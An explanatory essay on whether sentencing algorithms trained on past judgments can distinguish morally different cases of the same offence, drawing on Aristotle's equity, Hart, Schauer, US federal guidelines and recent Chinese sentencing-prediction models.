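# Rule-following and equity in algorithmic sentencing: can a model trained on past judgments tell apart morally different cases of the same offence?

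## What do rule-following and equity mean in sentencing?

Sentencing is the stage of a criminal case when a court decides the punishment for a person it has found guilty. Algorithmic sentencing is the use of computer programs in that decision. Some programs are trained on records of past judgments to estimate the sentence a judge would pass, and some courts have shown their judges recommendations of this kind. These programs raise an old question about how far a court should apply a general rule as written and how far it should fit the result to the particular case.

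Two hypothetical employees, A and B, each stole 2,000 from an employer, and neither had a criminal record. A spent the money on gambling. B spent it on medical treatment for a child and had begun to pay it back. Although the offence, the sum and the record are the same, many people would blame B less.

### What the conviction leaves open

Under the *Theft Act 1968*, which applies in England and Wales, a person commits theft by dishonestly appropriating someone else's property, intending to deprive the owner of it permanently. Under the Act, it is "immaterial" whether the thief acted for gain or for the thief's own benefit. So if the prosecution proves the elements of theft against both A and B, they are equally guilty, whether the money went to a bookmaker or to a hospital.

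The sentence depends on other facts, and German law separates the two questions sharply. Section 46 of the German Criminal Code makes the offender's guilt the basis of the sentence (English text in *Hate crime legislation in Germany*, from the OSCE, an intergovernmental security organisation). The court must weigh motives and aims, personal and financial circumstances, and conduct after the offence, including efforts to repay. It may not count anything that is already an element of the offence. Dishonesty therefore cannot raise A's sentence, because without it there would have been no theft. Any difference between A's and B's sentences must rest on facts outside the definition of theft.

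Lawyers call such facts aggravating circumstances when they raise the sentence and mitigating circumstances when they lower it. Neither changes which offence the person committed. The Sentencing Council, which writes sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, lists many of both in its theft guideline. Aggravating circumstances include previous convictions, hostility to the victim's race or religion, and attempts to hide evidence. Mitigating circumstances include a clean record, remorse, good character, immaturity, mental disorder, serious illness and caring for dependent relatives.

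Under that guideline, in force since 2016, the court first places the case in a grid by harm (mainly the sum lost) and culpability (the offender's role, the planning and the trust broken). If the 2,000 is in pounds and the employer suffered no significant further harm, both thefts fall in the band from £500 to £10,000. If both employees breached "some degree of trust", both also fall in the middle band of culpability. Both then have the same starting point, a high-level community order, which is served outside prison. The range around it runs from a low-level community order to 36 weeks in custody. The court can distinguish A from B only at the next step, when it adjusts for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.

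Even there, B's advantage is less secure than it seems in the story. Repayment can count as evidence of remorse if the court believes the remorse is genuine. But in April 2024 the list had no entry for theft out of need. It named poverty as one of several difficult personal circumstances, and it is expressly not exhaustive, so a judge could still take B's reason into account.

An older guideline on theft in breach of trust, which the Sentencing Council inherited from its predecessor, did name need as a ground of mitigation, but only "in exceptional circumstances". Credit for returning property depended on how voluntarily and promptly it was returned, so it would have mattered whether B started repaying before the employer noticed. A's gambling addiction would not have made the theft less serious, but it could have affected the type of sentence, for example by pointing towards supervision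 in the community instead of prison. The Sentencing Council's *Theft*, which contains companion principles from the same year, treats every thief as highly culpable because dishonesty is part of the offence, but lets the precise level vary with motive, planning and trust.

These lists reflect the principle of proportionality, that a sentence should match the seriousness of the act and the offender's blame for it. Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) makes this its fundamental principle of sentencing, which it states in terms of the "gravity of the offence" and the offender's "degree of responsibility". The two thefts are close to equal in gravity and differ mostly in responsibility, which no one can determine from a bank statement.

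### Rules, standards and the case nobody listed

A legislature could replace such weighing with a rule that anyone who steals between 1,000 and 5,000 from an employer serves six months. A rule fixes the result in advance from listed facts, whereas a standard, such as "a proportionate sentence", leaves the weighing to the judge. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of the choice, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and a court gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules typically cost more than standards to write but less to apply.

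Kaplow treats a rule's level of detail as a separate matter. A rule may be short, or it may have fifty exceptions, including one for a child's medical treatment. However long the rule is, a fact that no one thought to list cannot change how it applies.

Aristotle's *Of equity*, Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, is the classic account of that gap. People praise equity as better than justice, yet if the two differ, it is odd that both should be good. Aristotle answers that equity is itself a kind of justice, better only than the result of applying a law whose general wording fails in the case at hand.

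Aristotle argues that every law is general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct. A legislator who must still make a law on such a matter writes down what holds for most cases, knowing that it will not hold for all. Aristotle attributes this defect to "the nature of the subject-matter", meaning the variety of human action, rather than to the law or the lawgiver. When an exceptional case arises, he thinks it right to fill the gap with the provision the lawgiver would have written had the case occurred to him.

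Aristotle compares a decree for a particular case to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos. Because lead bends, the ruler could take the shape of an irregular stone. He argues that a decree should adapt to the facts of its case in the same way.

Equity here means correcting a general rule in a case where applying it as written would be unjust, not the work of the English courts of equity or equality between social groups. It is narrower than kindness, because Aristotle's test is what the lawmaker would have provided, not what the judge might prefer. Under the imagined six-month rule, B's claim would depend on whether the legislature had overlooked parents in B's position or had considered them and chosen to make no exception. A legislature could easily foresee that some people steal out of need, and the rule-makers behind the older English guideline did consider them and deliberately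 conceded little. So it is not obvious that equity, strictly understood, would help B under such a rule. Under a proportionality standard B may not need it, since the judge can weigh the motive as ordinary mitigation.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives a more generous account of equity. A law on wounding cannot list every kind and size of weapon, so the lawmaker words it broadly. A man who hits someone while wearing a finger-ring then falls under it, although he is "innocent really". Equity here means considering the accused's intentions more than the act, "the whole story" more than one detail, and what the person has usually been like. This resembles a modern list of mitigating circumstances. But the ring case is about whether the man is guilty, whereas A and B are both guilty and only their punishment is undecided.

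*Aristotle's Original Idea* (2025) reads Aristotle's doctrine of leniency with computers in mind, and treats it purely as reasoning that repairs an unavoidable failing of written law, not as sympathy or pity. It compares the exceptional case to an everyday inference: turning on the switch lights the lamp, unless there is no electricity. No one can list every such exception in advance, so a reasoner needs a way to recognise one when it arises. This reading fits the *Ethics* well but the *Rhetoric* less well, because Aristotle also asks there for mercy towards human weakness.

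Modern law often builds the correction into its rules. English courts must follow any relevant guideline unless doing so would be "contrary to the interests of justice". A departure is a sentence that differs from what a guideline, usual range or recommendation indicates. A lighter sentence for B within the guideline range would be ordinary mitigation, while one below the range would be a departure. When courts should depart is a separate and disputed question.

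### When are two cases alike?

Both sides of that dispute can appeal to the maxim that courts should treat like cases alike. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, warns that people often confuse this maxim with two other ideas, the rationale for reasoning by analogy from earlier cases and the value of coherence. The maxim settles less than it seems to, even when it is kept separate from those ideas.

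Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others. In "Justice and Morality", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues that the maxim "treat like cases alike" therefore remains "an empty form" until someone establishes which respects are relevant. It is not unjust to punish red-haired murderers like other murderers, and it would be unjust to single them out. It would be equally unjust to refuse to distinguish the sane from the insane. Both conclusions depend on a judgment about whether hair colour or sanity is relevant, which the maxim does not provide.

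Hart thought that when a court merely applies the law, the law itself usually supplies this judgment. That is plainly true of the conviction, because the definition of theft makes A and B alike. The law gives much less guidance on the sentence. Under the Canadian code, similar offenders should receive similar sentences for similar offences in similar circumstances, but the judge decides what "similar" means each time. Someone who thinks motive matters will see A and B as different cases and object to equal sentences, while someone who thinks only the loss and the breach of trust matter will see them as alike and object to unequal ones.

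This makes inconsistency hard to detect from outside. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk assessment tools, points out that two judges may reach opposite results in what looks like the same type of case without either being inconsistent. The more experienced judge may have noticed a small but relevant detail that the other missed. Someone who sees only the two outcomes cannot tell whether they differ because of insight or carelessness.

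Computer scientists faced Hart's problem when they tried to turn the maxim of treating like cases alike into a measurement. Their notion of individual fairness requires that people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar outcomes, which calls for a numerical measure of the distance between any two people. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, observes that it is unclear how decision-makers should obtain this measure. He adds that even a model that satisfies the requirement generalises across everyone who shares the same features. Such a model falls short of the ideal of individual justice, on which each person deserves to be assessed as a unique case.

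### Three kinds of system

A sentencing model is a program trained to output the sentence that judges gave in past cases with similar inputs. It learns from labelled examples, each of which pairs the recorded information about a past case (the input, stored as fields or text) with the outcome of that case (the label).

*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example. In Hunan province in 2021, a man named Deng cheated a victim out of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber that was for sale. After his arrest he confessed, compensated the victim and obtained the victim's forgiveness. Those facts are the input, and the label is the sentence, three years in prison. The judge reasoned that 50,000 yuan counts as a "huge" sum in Hunan, which carries three to ten years, and that the confession and forgiveness justified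 a reduced sentence. The printed facts don't indicate why Deng wanted the money, so if he had a sick child, a model couldn't learn from this example that it mattered.

The label can lose information too. Chen and colleagues note that most earlier models choose among bands such as six to nine months. Two offenders with different sentences can therefore have the same label. Their own model first produces a specific length, but they still score it by band. They also removed cases with a prison term of zero from their main data set, so B would not be among the examples if the judge had given B no prison time. Other designs follow the judge's procedure more closely. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes an earlier model for intentional injury that moves from a starting point to a benchmark sentence and then to the sentence the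 court announces.

A risk score estimates the chance that a person will reoffend or be rearrested. The model is trained to predict a later event, such as a new arrest, rather than a sentence. A's gambling might raise the score, and B's emergency might be unlikely to recur, but neither prediction would measure blame, because a person can have done something terrible and be very unlikely to do it again.

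The third kind is a general language model, the technology behind chatbots, which is given the facts of a case and asked for a sentence. Chen and colleagues tested several models on two sets of Chinese cases, with ten possible sentencing bands. The largest, a Qwen3 model from 2025, matched the judge's band in 37% of cases in one set and 38% in the other when it answered directly. The smallest Qwen3 model matched it in 15% and 11%. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that they trained on past cases, matched it in 35% and 42%. Stronger general models have appeared since.

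Scores like these measure agreement with judges over a whole set of cases, so they are a poor guide to how a model would treat A and B. If one employee theft in a hundred resembles B's, a model that ignored motive would lose at most one percentage point of accuracy and might still look excellent.

The more specific question is therefore whether any of these systems can give A and B different sentences, for the right reason, when the difference between them is rare in past cases or was never recorded. The reason matters because a model might favour B only because B's case came from a district with lenient judges. Rarity is, at least in principle, a matter of degree, so more data or better reasoning might help. A missing record is harder to overcome because, as Binns notes, a trained model generally returns identical outputs for identical inputs. If *f* is the model and *x* is the recorded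 input, then *x*(A) = *x*(B) implies *f*(*x*(A)) = *f*(*x*(B)), however good *f* is. A language model that picks its words partly at random could still give A and B different sentences, but only by luck. A judge can get the missing information by asking B what the money was for.

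## Should courts depart from rules for the unusual case?

B's answer helps only if the judge is free to act on it. Under the imagined six-month rule, a judge who believed B entirely would still have to imprison B for as long as A. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether that is a defect in the rule or the purpose of having one. There is also some evidence on the question from the United States, which has tried sentencing with almost no rules, with binding rules and with advisory ones.

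### The case for rules that bind

Marvin Frankel became a federal judge in New York in 1965 and had to sentence someone within a week or two. Frankel (1986) later recalled that law school had taught him nothing directly relevant to the task and that almost none of the other judges were better prepared. The law allowed anything from no prison time to 25 years for a federal bank robbery. Frankel soon concluded that the sentence depended less on the robber or the robbery than on which judge got the case.

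In *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1972), Frankel used this observation to attack the whole system. In passages reprinted in Cogan's *A century after his birth, just a few choice quotes* (2020), he calls judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable" for a society that professes the rule of law. He argued that sentences mostly reflected the judge's own "character, bias, neurosis, and daily vagary", against the usual defence that these powers let judges fit the sentence to the individual defendant. He also objected that judges commonly gave no reasons, so defendants could not tell a considered sentence from a whim.

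This is a serious problem for anyone who wants leniency for B. If one judge gives B probation while a judge in the next courtroom sentences another parent to a year in prison for the same thing, B was lucky, and it is hard to call the result individual justice.

Frankel wanted thieves' sentences to reflect their personal circumstances, but he wanted a commission to set the approximate weight of each circumstance so that it would stop varying with "judicial tastes". In *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*, Heller quotes a passage in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein credits Frankel with also proposing "computers as an aid toward orderly thought in sentencing". Frankel's evidence was largely anecdotal, but experiments in which many judges sentenced the same file soon supported it. His argument shows that unguided discretion is an unreliable way to get individual justice, but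 not that a guideline should bind a judge who can see that its result is wrong.

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) gives an argument for that further step. He describes a rule as a generalisation that serves some purpose but fits it imperfectly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. Some decision-makers treat the age limit as a rule of thumb and go back to its purpose whenever the two conflict. Others follow the limit because it is the limit, even where that serves the purpose badly. Schauer argues that only the second group is following a rule. If a rule gives way whenever its result looks wrong, people decide exactly as they would without it.

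Schauer defends binding officials to rules mainly as a way to limit their power. He thinks people often overstate the benefits of certainty and predictability. A police officer told to ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour has little power over drivers, whereas one told to "ensure safe driving" has a great deal. Officials who may reconsider, case by case, whether to follow a rule will usually decide in favour of more power for themselves. On this view, the six-month rule exists partly so that legislators, rather than several hundred judges, decide which excuses count.

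Schauer does not conclude that all law should work this way. He thinks a legal system can rest largely on discretion, and that American law in practice treats most rules as strong presumptions, which judges follow unless there is a good enough reason not to. An obvious objection is that a judge cannot know whether anything outweighs the rule without examining everything that might. Schauer tentatively answers that the judge takes a "peek", a quick check that falls well short of a full inquiry. A peek might well be enough to notice what is unusual about B's case, provided that someone has told the judge about the child, but a program with no input for motive cannot make that check.

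A more popular argument for rules, that they treat like cases alike, is weaker than it sounds. The standard philosophical defence of following rules concedes that even the best rules will require some morally worse decisions, and *Legal Formalism, Agent Neutrality, and Comparative Justice* argues that the appeal to like treatment is inconsistent with that defence. The example of A and B suggests why, since a rule that ignores motive gives equal treatment to people who may not be alike. The remaining argument is about knowledge. It holds, roughly, that judges who look for exceptions will make more mistakes than they would by following the rule, which could at least be tested.

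Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards adds the question of cost, and here the answer depends on frequency. Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply each time, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply, with *R* greater than *S* and *r* less than *s*. Over *n* cases the rule is cheaper when

*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

If a detailed tariff takes 900 more hours to draft than the phrase "a proportionate sentence" and saves three hours per case, it recovers the extra drafting time after 300 cases. Ordinary thefts from employers would pass that number quickly. Thefts to pay for a child's treatment might never reach it, in which case working out the right tariff for them in advance would waste time. Kaplow's reasoning therefore only partly supports the use of rules. It favours rules for common cases and a standard for rare ones, at least until a court's first decision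 on a rare case becomes a precedent and starts to work as a rule. To complete the comparison, someone would also have to put a value on the harm of a wrong sentence.

### The case for judging the individual

In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum joins Aristotle's idea of equity to the Roman writer Seneca's defence of mercy. She argues that close attention to a case and leniency tend to go together in practice, although a closer look could also make an offender seem worse. A judge who follows how a person came to commit a crime will often find pressures and bad luck that many people, perhaps including the judge, would not have withstood. Nussbaum compares this to reading a novel, in which the reader understands a character from the inside without having to approve of what the character does. The offender is still guilty and deserves blame, but the judge may punish less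 than the offence alone would warrant.

B obviously benefits from such a reading, and A may too. "Spent it on gambling" leaves out the debts, the lies and the attempts to stop, which a novelist would describe. Attention to the whole story could therefore narrow the gap between A's and B's sentences as well as widen it.

Nussbaum gives a good reason for a court to hear the defendant's story. Her argument answers Frankel less well, because judges may find some lives easier to imagine than others, and a defendant whose life resembles the judge's has an advantage unrelated to blame.

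In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court made a version of the argument for individual judgment part of constitutional law. Four years earlier it had struck down death penalty laws that gave juries almost no guidance, and North Carolina responded by making the death sentence mandatory for first-degree murder. James Woodson had stayed in a car as lookout while two other men went into a shop, where one of them shot the cashier. The man who went in with the gunman pleaded guilty to lesser offences and avoided a death sentence. Woodson, who said the gunman had forced him to take part, went to trial and was sentenced to death.

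The Court overturned the sentence by five votes to four. The lead opinion, by three justices, objected that the statute treated convicted people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass". It required the sentencer to consider the individual's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. It also noted that when death had been mandatory in the past, juries often acquitted people they thought did not deserve to die. Those juries were still exercising discretion, but through verdicts they did not have to explain. The same problem can arise with mandatory sentences for many offences other than murder.

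For adults, the Court has confined that requirement to the death penalty, although *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) extended it to juveniles facing life without parole. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), a man with no previous felony convictions had received a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing 672 grams of cocaine, so the judge could not take his record into account. He asked the Court to extend *Woodson*, and it refused by five votes to four, reasoning that death differs in kind from every other punishment. An American legislature could therefore adopt the six-month rule, and B would have no constitutional right to an individual assessment. But *Harmelin* concerns what the Constitution requires, and it offers little reason to think that personal circumstances matter less morally for a sentence of life without parole than for a death sentence.

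### The federal guidelines as a test

Congress took up Frankel's idea in 1984 and created a commission to write sentencing guidelines for the federal courts. The guidelines took effect in November 1987 and bound judges until 2005. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales*, treats them as an attempt to control judges by algorithm, with a committee in place of computer code. They were therefore the closest thing to a large trial of automated sentencing before there was software to do it.

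The guidelines use a grid of 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history, which makes 258 boxes, most containing a range in months. The judge starts from a base level for the offence, adds or subtracts levels for listed facts, and reads off the range. The top of a range may generally exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater. While the guidelines were mandatory, a judge could leave the range only for a circumstance of a kind or degree that the commission had not adequately considered. This is close to Aristotle's test of whether the lawmaker overlooked something.

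Suppose A and B had stolen their 2,000 dollars from a federal agency. Under the 2004 manual, both would start at level 6 with the lowest criminal history, for a range of zero to six months. A judge could have given either of them probation, so the grid would have done B little harm. The grid was more restrictive for larger sums. At 200,000 dollars, the level rises to 16 and the range to 21 to 27 months, before any reduction. Their sentences could then differ by at most six months, unless one of them qualified for a different level or a departure.

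B was unlikely to get a departure. Under the manual, family responsibilities were "not ordinarily relevant" and personal financial difficulties were not a ground for departure. Gambling addiction was not a ground either, so A would have done no better. B's early repayment could support a reduction for accepting responsibility, but a guilty plea normally earned the same reduction. It was hard to argue that the commission had overlooked families, money trouble or gambling, since it had plainly considered all three.

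Two studies from 1999 found that the grid modestly reduced the differences between judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith, in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, compared judges within courthouses that assign cases at random, where judges see similar mixes of defendants over time. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, in *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, found that the judge's identity explained about 2.3% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and about 1.2% afterwards.

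These figures measure only half of the problem. The encyclopedia article *Sentencing* notes that critics of discretion objected both to different sentences for similar offenders and to identical sentences for substantially different ones. If every judge gave A and B 24 months, the gap between judges would be zero, which would count as a complete success by this measure. The figures also leave out the prosecutor's choice of charge, and critics argued that much of the discretion had moved to prosecutors, who do not explain their choices in open court.

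Many judges hated the federal sentencing guidelines. Noonan, in *Power, Knowledge, and Relationships Within the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, quotes Judge Jed Rakoff's complaint that the system picks out "a few arbitrary factors" from a complex case and gives them "equally arbitrary weights". Adelman and Deitrich, in *Marvin Frankel's Mistakes and the Need to Rethink Federal Sentencing*, report that people who study the subject generally agree the guidelines failed, at least in their binding form. Some of this criticism reflects how the federal commission wrote them. Minnesota's much simpler guidelines, which date from 1980, met with far less hostility. But Rakoff's objection can be made against any list of weighted factors, including the weights inside a trained model.

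### What changed after *Booker*

The binding period ended with *United States v. Booker* (2005). On the facts the jury found, the top of Freddie Booker's guideline range was 21 years and 10 months. The judge found that he had handled a further 566 grams of crack cocaine and had obstructed justice, and sentenced him to 30 years. The Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, a ground that had little to do with mercy. To fix this, the Court could have required juries to find all such facts. Instead, a different majority of justices made the guidelines advisory, so judges must still calculate the range but need not sentence within it.

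A judge soon used the new freedom in the unusual case of Brian Gall, who had sold ecstasy as a university student. Gall left the drug ring after several months, stopped using drugs, finished his degree and found steady work in construction, all before prosecutors charged him. The guideline range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence by seven votes to two in *Gall v. United States* (2007). Such a sentence would have been much harder to defend when the guidelines were binding.

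Sentences depended more on which judge a defendant drew after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) compared judges within the same courthouses. When the guidelines were mandatory, a defendant who drew a judge one standard deviation harsher than average served about 2.8 months more than one who drew an average judge. That gap roughly doubled once the guidelines became advisory. The share of sentences within the recommended range also fell, from about seven in ten just before *Booker* to a little over four in ten in the early 2020s, although prosecutors themselves requested many of the lower sentences.

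Real differences between defendants are unlikely to explain the wider gap, because cases are assigned at random and judges in one courthouse receive similar defendants on average. Much of the increase must come from the judges, as Frankel would have predicted. But the freedom that widened the gap between judges also spared Gall, and it can widen that gap further while sparing more defendants like him. Nobody has measured how often the people who benefited deserved to, and it is not clear how anyone could without first settling what each of them deserved.

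Federal sentencing has since moved further from binding guidelines. In November 2025 the commission amended its manual to eliminate formal departures. Judges now calculate the range and then go straight to the broad factors Congress listed, including the offender's history and characteristics.

### Would machine judges change what courts value?

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), the American law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from "codified justice", which favours standardisation over discretion. They expect automation to push courts towards codified justice. Codified justice is older than AI, and according to a review of their article on the legal website Jotwell, they give the federal sentencing guidelines as an earlier example.

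Re and Solow-Niederman's main claim is that machine judging changes what people want from courts, as well as leading the law to adjust its rules. They call this change in values "value updating". Machine decisions are cheap and look impartial, and companies have a reason to advertise both qualities. Discretion is expensive and its benefits are hard to count, so people who grow used to machine decisions may come to see it as waste. The law itself might then change to fit the machine. Their example is murder, where a moral requirement such as a "malignant heart" gives way to elements that a program can measure. If theft law changed in the same way, motive would no longer be relevant to the sentence, and B would have no legal ground to complain that the program had ignored it.

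*The computer*, a chapter on sentencing by machine, raises an older version of the worry. It argues that once the law has fixed every relevant category in advance, the judge "has no need to see the criminal" and can have a secretary collect the answers.

The history of the guidelines only partly fits Re and Solow-Niederman's prediction. Seventeen years of binding codified justice did not persuade judges that discretion was wasteful. Many resented the grid throughout and used their discretion when *Booker* restored it, perhaps because they remembered the earlier system or had become judges to exercise their own judgment. Neither reason would protect discretion for long in courts where machines decided most cases. Re and Solow-Niederman do not think the shift toward codified justice is inevitable. They consider dividing the work between people and machines, but see most promise in a larger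 role for government in shaping the market for such systems.

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues instead that people should evaluate a judge's results and ignore the process behind them. He proposes a contest in which a program and, for example, ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do, Volokh considers it good enough to decide cases. He doesn't require it to match the best judges, because most defendants don't get one of them.

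Volokh answers the claim that machines cannot follow rules or show mercy by judging them on the opinions they write. He imagines one program that reasons from legal rules and another that generates millions of opinions and filters them against precedent. If a panel finds the second program's opinions more faithful to the law, he sees no reason to prefer the first. He argues that the panel can also look for compassionate judgments, and that a machine that produces them is useful even if it feels nothing. He concedes that a program's stated reasons may not be what caused its decision, but he thinks this is often true of people too.

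Some critics reject comparing human and AI judges by their decisions alone. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, which argues against AI judges, cites Sourdin and Cornes's view that a judge without empathy cannot respond properly to the emotions behind a case. Volokh would ask whether the lack of empathy shows in the decisions. If it never does, the objection must rest on something other than the quality of the sentence, such as a defendant's claim to be heard by another person. Volokh takes that claim seriously as a question of whether the public will accept AI judges, but he expects their speed and low cost to win most people over.

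His comparison with ordinary judges is a fair answer to anyone who compares machines with an ideal court, but it works less well for the unusual case. A program could win the contest on a hundred routine thefts and fail badly on B's, just as a model can score well on accuracy while giving no weight to a rare motive. The contest would need many cases like B's, and pairs of cases that differ only in motive. Volokh suggests a similar check for prejudice, in which testers change a witness's race or sex and see whether the result changes. Even then, if the file never mentioned the child, the panel could find an opinion sending B to prison well reasoned, humane in tone and entirely persuasive, because it can judge only what it is shown.

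## What does a model learn from sentences that judges passed inconsistently?

Like Volokh's panel, a sentencing model can base its answer only on what is in the file. It also learns from judges who often disagreed about similar cases. Depending on the kind of disagreement, training can average it out, reproduce it, or erase a distinction that a judge was right to draw.

### From old judgments to predictions

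To train a model on past judgments, researchers turn each one into a labelled example by separating the facts the court set out from the sentence it passed. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *CAIL2018*, started with 5.7 million criminal documents from China's official website for court judgments. The documents share a standard layout, so a program could copy the facts from one part and search another for the charge, the relevant articles of law and the prison term. The researchers removed documents that were not judgments, cases with more than one defendant, and charges that appeared fewer than 30 times. That left 2,676,075 examples, about 1.7 million for training and the rest for testing.

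A model can only do arithmetic, so the facts have to become numbers. Recorded fields, such as a sum of 2,000 or zero previous convictions, are numbers already. For text, a program assigns each word a list of numbers, and the model combines these lists into a prediction using further numbers called weights. Before training, the predictions are close to useless. The training program uses a formula called a loss to measure how far the predictions are from the labels, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After many repetitions, the researchers test the model on cases not used in training.

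During training, the sentence each judge passed counts as the right answer, so the loss is just as large when a prediction differs from a careless judge's sentence as when it differs by the same amount from a careful judge's.

### Why the prediction is an average

Suppose that *n* past cases have identical recorded inputs and that the judges passed sentences *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The model has to return a single number *c* for all of them. A common choice of loss is the squared error, which for these cases adds up to

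*L*(*c*) = (*y*₁ − *c*)² + … + (*y*ₙ − *c*)².

The slope of this curve is −2 times the sum of the differences *y*ᵢ − *c*. It is zero when *c* is the average of the sentences, because the differences then cancel. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction therefore approaches E[sentence | inputs], the average sentence among all cases with those inputs.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 past thefts from employers with the same recorded sum, offence and criminal record, and no field for motive. Ninety of the thieves were like A, and judges gave them 6 months on average. Ten were like B and got 1 month on average. The best single prediction is (90 × 6 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 5.5 months, so the model gives both A and B 5.5 months, a sentence that possibly no judge in the data ever passed. That is half a month less than the average for people like A and five and a half times the average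 for people like B.

Other loss functions produce different predictions. Suppose every thief like A got exactly 6 months and every thief like B exactly 1. A model that minimises absolute error predicts the median of the 100 sentences, which is 6 months. A model that predicts the most common band of sentences puts both thieves in the band that contains 6 months. B would do even worse under either of these than under squared error, and all three must give B the same sentence as A.

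Some Chinese models build this uniformity into their design. They follow the steps of the sentencing guidelines and use one fixed constant for the influence of everything outside the guidelines. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* points out that this influence may vary from case to case. If B's motive were one of those outside factors, such a model would apply the same constant to B as to A, who had no such motive.

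### Predicting prison terms from text

The obvious remedy is to give the model the court's own account of the case, which might mention the child. The CAIL2018 data made this possible on a large scale. *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which teams used that data to predict the prison term in months from the facts. Entrants found that simple linear regression did poorly, and most sorted cases into bands instead. Many improved their results greatly by using hand-written methods to extract details such as the sum of money and people's ages, which suggests that the models of the time missed a good deal of what was in the text.

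The best score was 78.22 out of 100, but that figure measures closeness and not the share of correct answers. For a true term of *t* months and a predicted term of *p* months, the organisers calculated

*d* = |log(*t* + 1) − log(*p* + 1)|

and gave full marks if *d* was at most 0.2, with marks falling in steps to zero once *d* exceeded 1. If the logarithms are natural ones, any prediction from 10 to 14 months gets full marks for a 12-month sentence. A model that answered 5.5 months for all 100 thefts would get full marks on the ninety that drew 6 months and nothing on the ten that drew 1 month, for an overall score of 90.

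Current systems are much more elaborate. Chen and colleagues built one in 2026 from a small Qwen3 language model, which can search statutes, legal books, more than ten million past judgments and 200 official sentencing guidelines while it works on a case. It lists the factors relevant to the sentence and then gives a term. During training, 80% of the reward depended on whether the term fell in the judge's band, and 20% on the quality of the listed factors, which a second language model rated.

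Chen and colleagues report that this system chose the right band, out of ten, in 46% of cases drawn from CAIL2018 and 44% of cases in a separate set. These results are not directly comparable with the 78.2% accuracy on prison terms that Xiao and colleagues reported for a simple neural network in 2018, because Chen and colleagues selected and sorted the cases differently. A network of the same general type gets only 39% on their version of the data. Their system scores just 29 out of 100 on a measure that gives each band equal weight, however few cases it contains, so it evidently does worse on the less common sentences.

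Even a perfect system would score below 100%. If two judges would have given the same defendant different terms, a system cannot tell from the facts which judge the defendant drew. Some of the missing 54% must come from this inconsistency, but accuracy figures alone cannot show how much.

Language models are better at detecting mitigation than at deciding how much weight to give it. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on writing the reasoning and outcome for 1,022 Chinese criminal cases. The best scores, out of 1, were 0.977 for naming the charge, 0.974 for detecting mitigation and 0.786 for the length of the penalty. The penalty score again measures how close the prediction is to the actual sentence, so predicting about 9.4 months for a 12-month sentence would earn 0.786. The mitigation score depends only on whether the model correctly reports that a defendant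 had some mitigating circumstance, so a model could get full marks for mitigation in B's case by noticing the repayment but overlooking the child.

Some developers deliberately pull predictions towards the usual sentence. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained small language models on Chinese judgments from 2024 to 2026. One component of their reward is highest when the predicted term equals the average for the charge, and falls along a bell curve on either side. If the 100 thefts were the only training data for the charge, this component would be 0.95 for a prediction of 6 months and 0.01 for a prediction of 1 month, even for B. It makes up only a sixteenth of the whole reward, so a model that recognised B's case could still increase its total reward by predicting the right sentence. The component does seem to improve predictions overall. When the researchers removed it together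 with two related ones, one model's sentence score fell from 0.54 to 0.48.

### Scatter and shared leaning

Elizabeth Tiarks, a criminal lawyer whom Freiberger (2024) interviewed for *AI be the judge*, asks why anyone who considers judges' decisions problematic would train a program on them. The answer depends on whether the problem is noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, or bias, which is an error in the same direction across many decisions. Averaging reduces noise but not bias.

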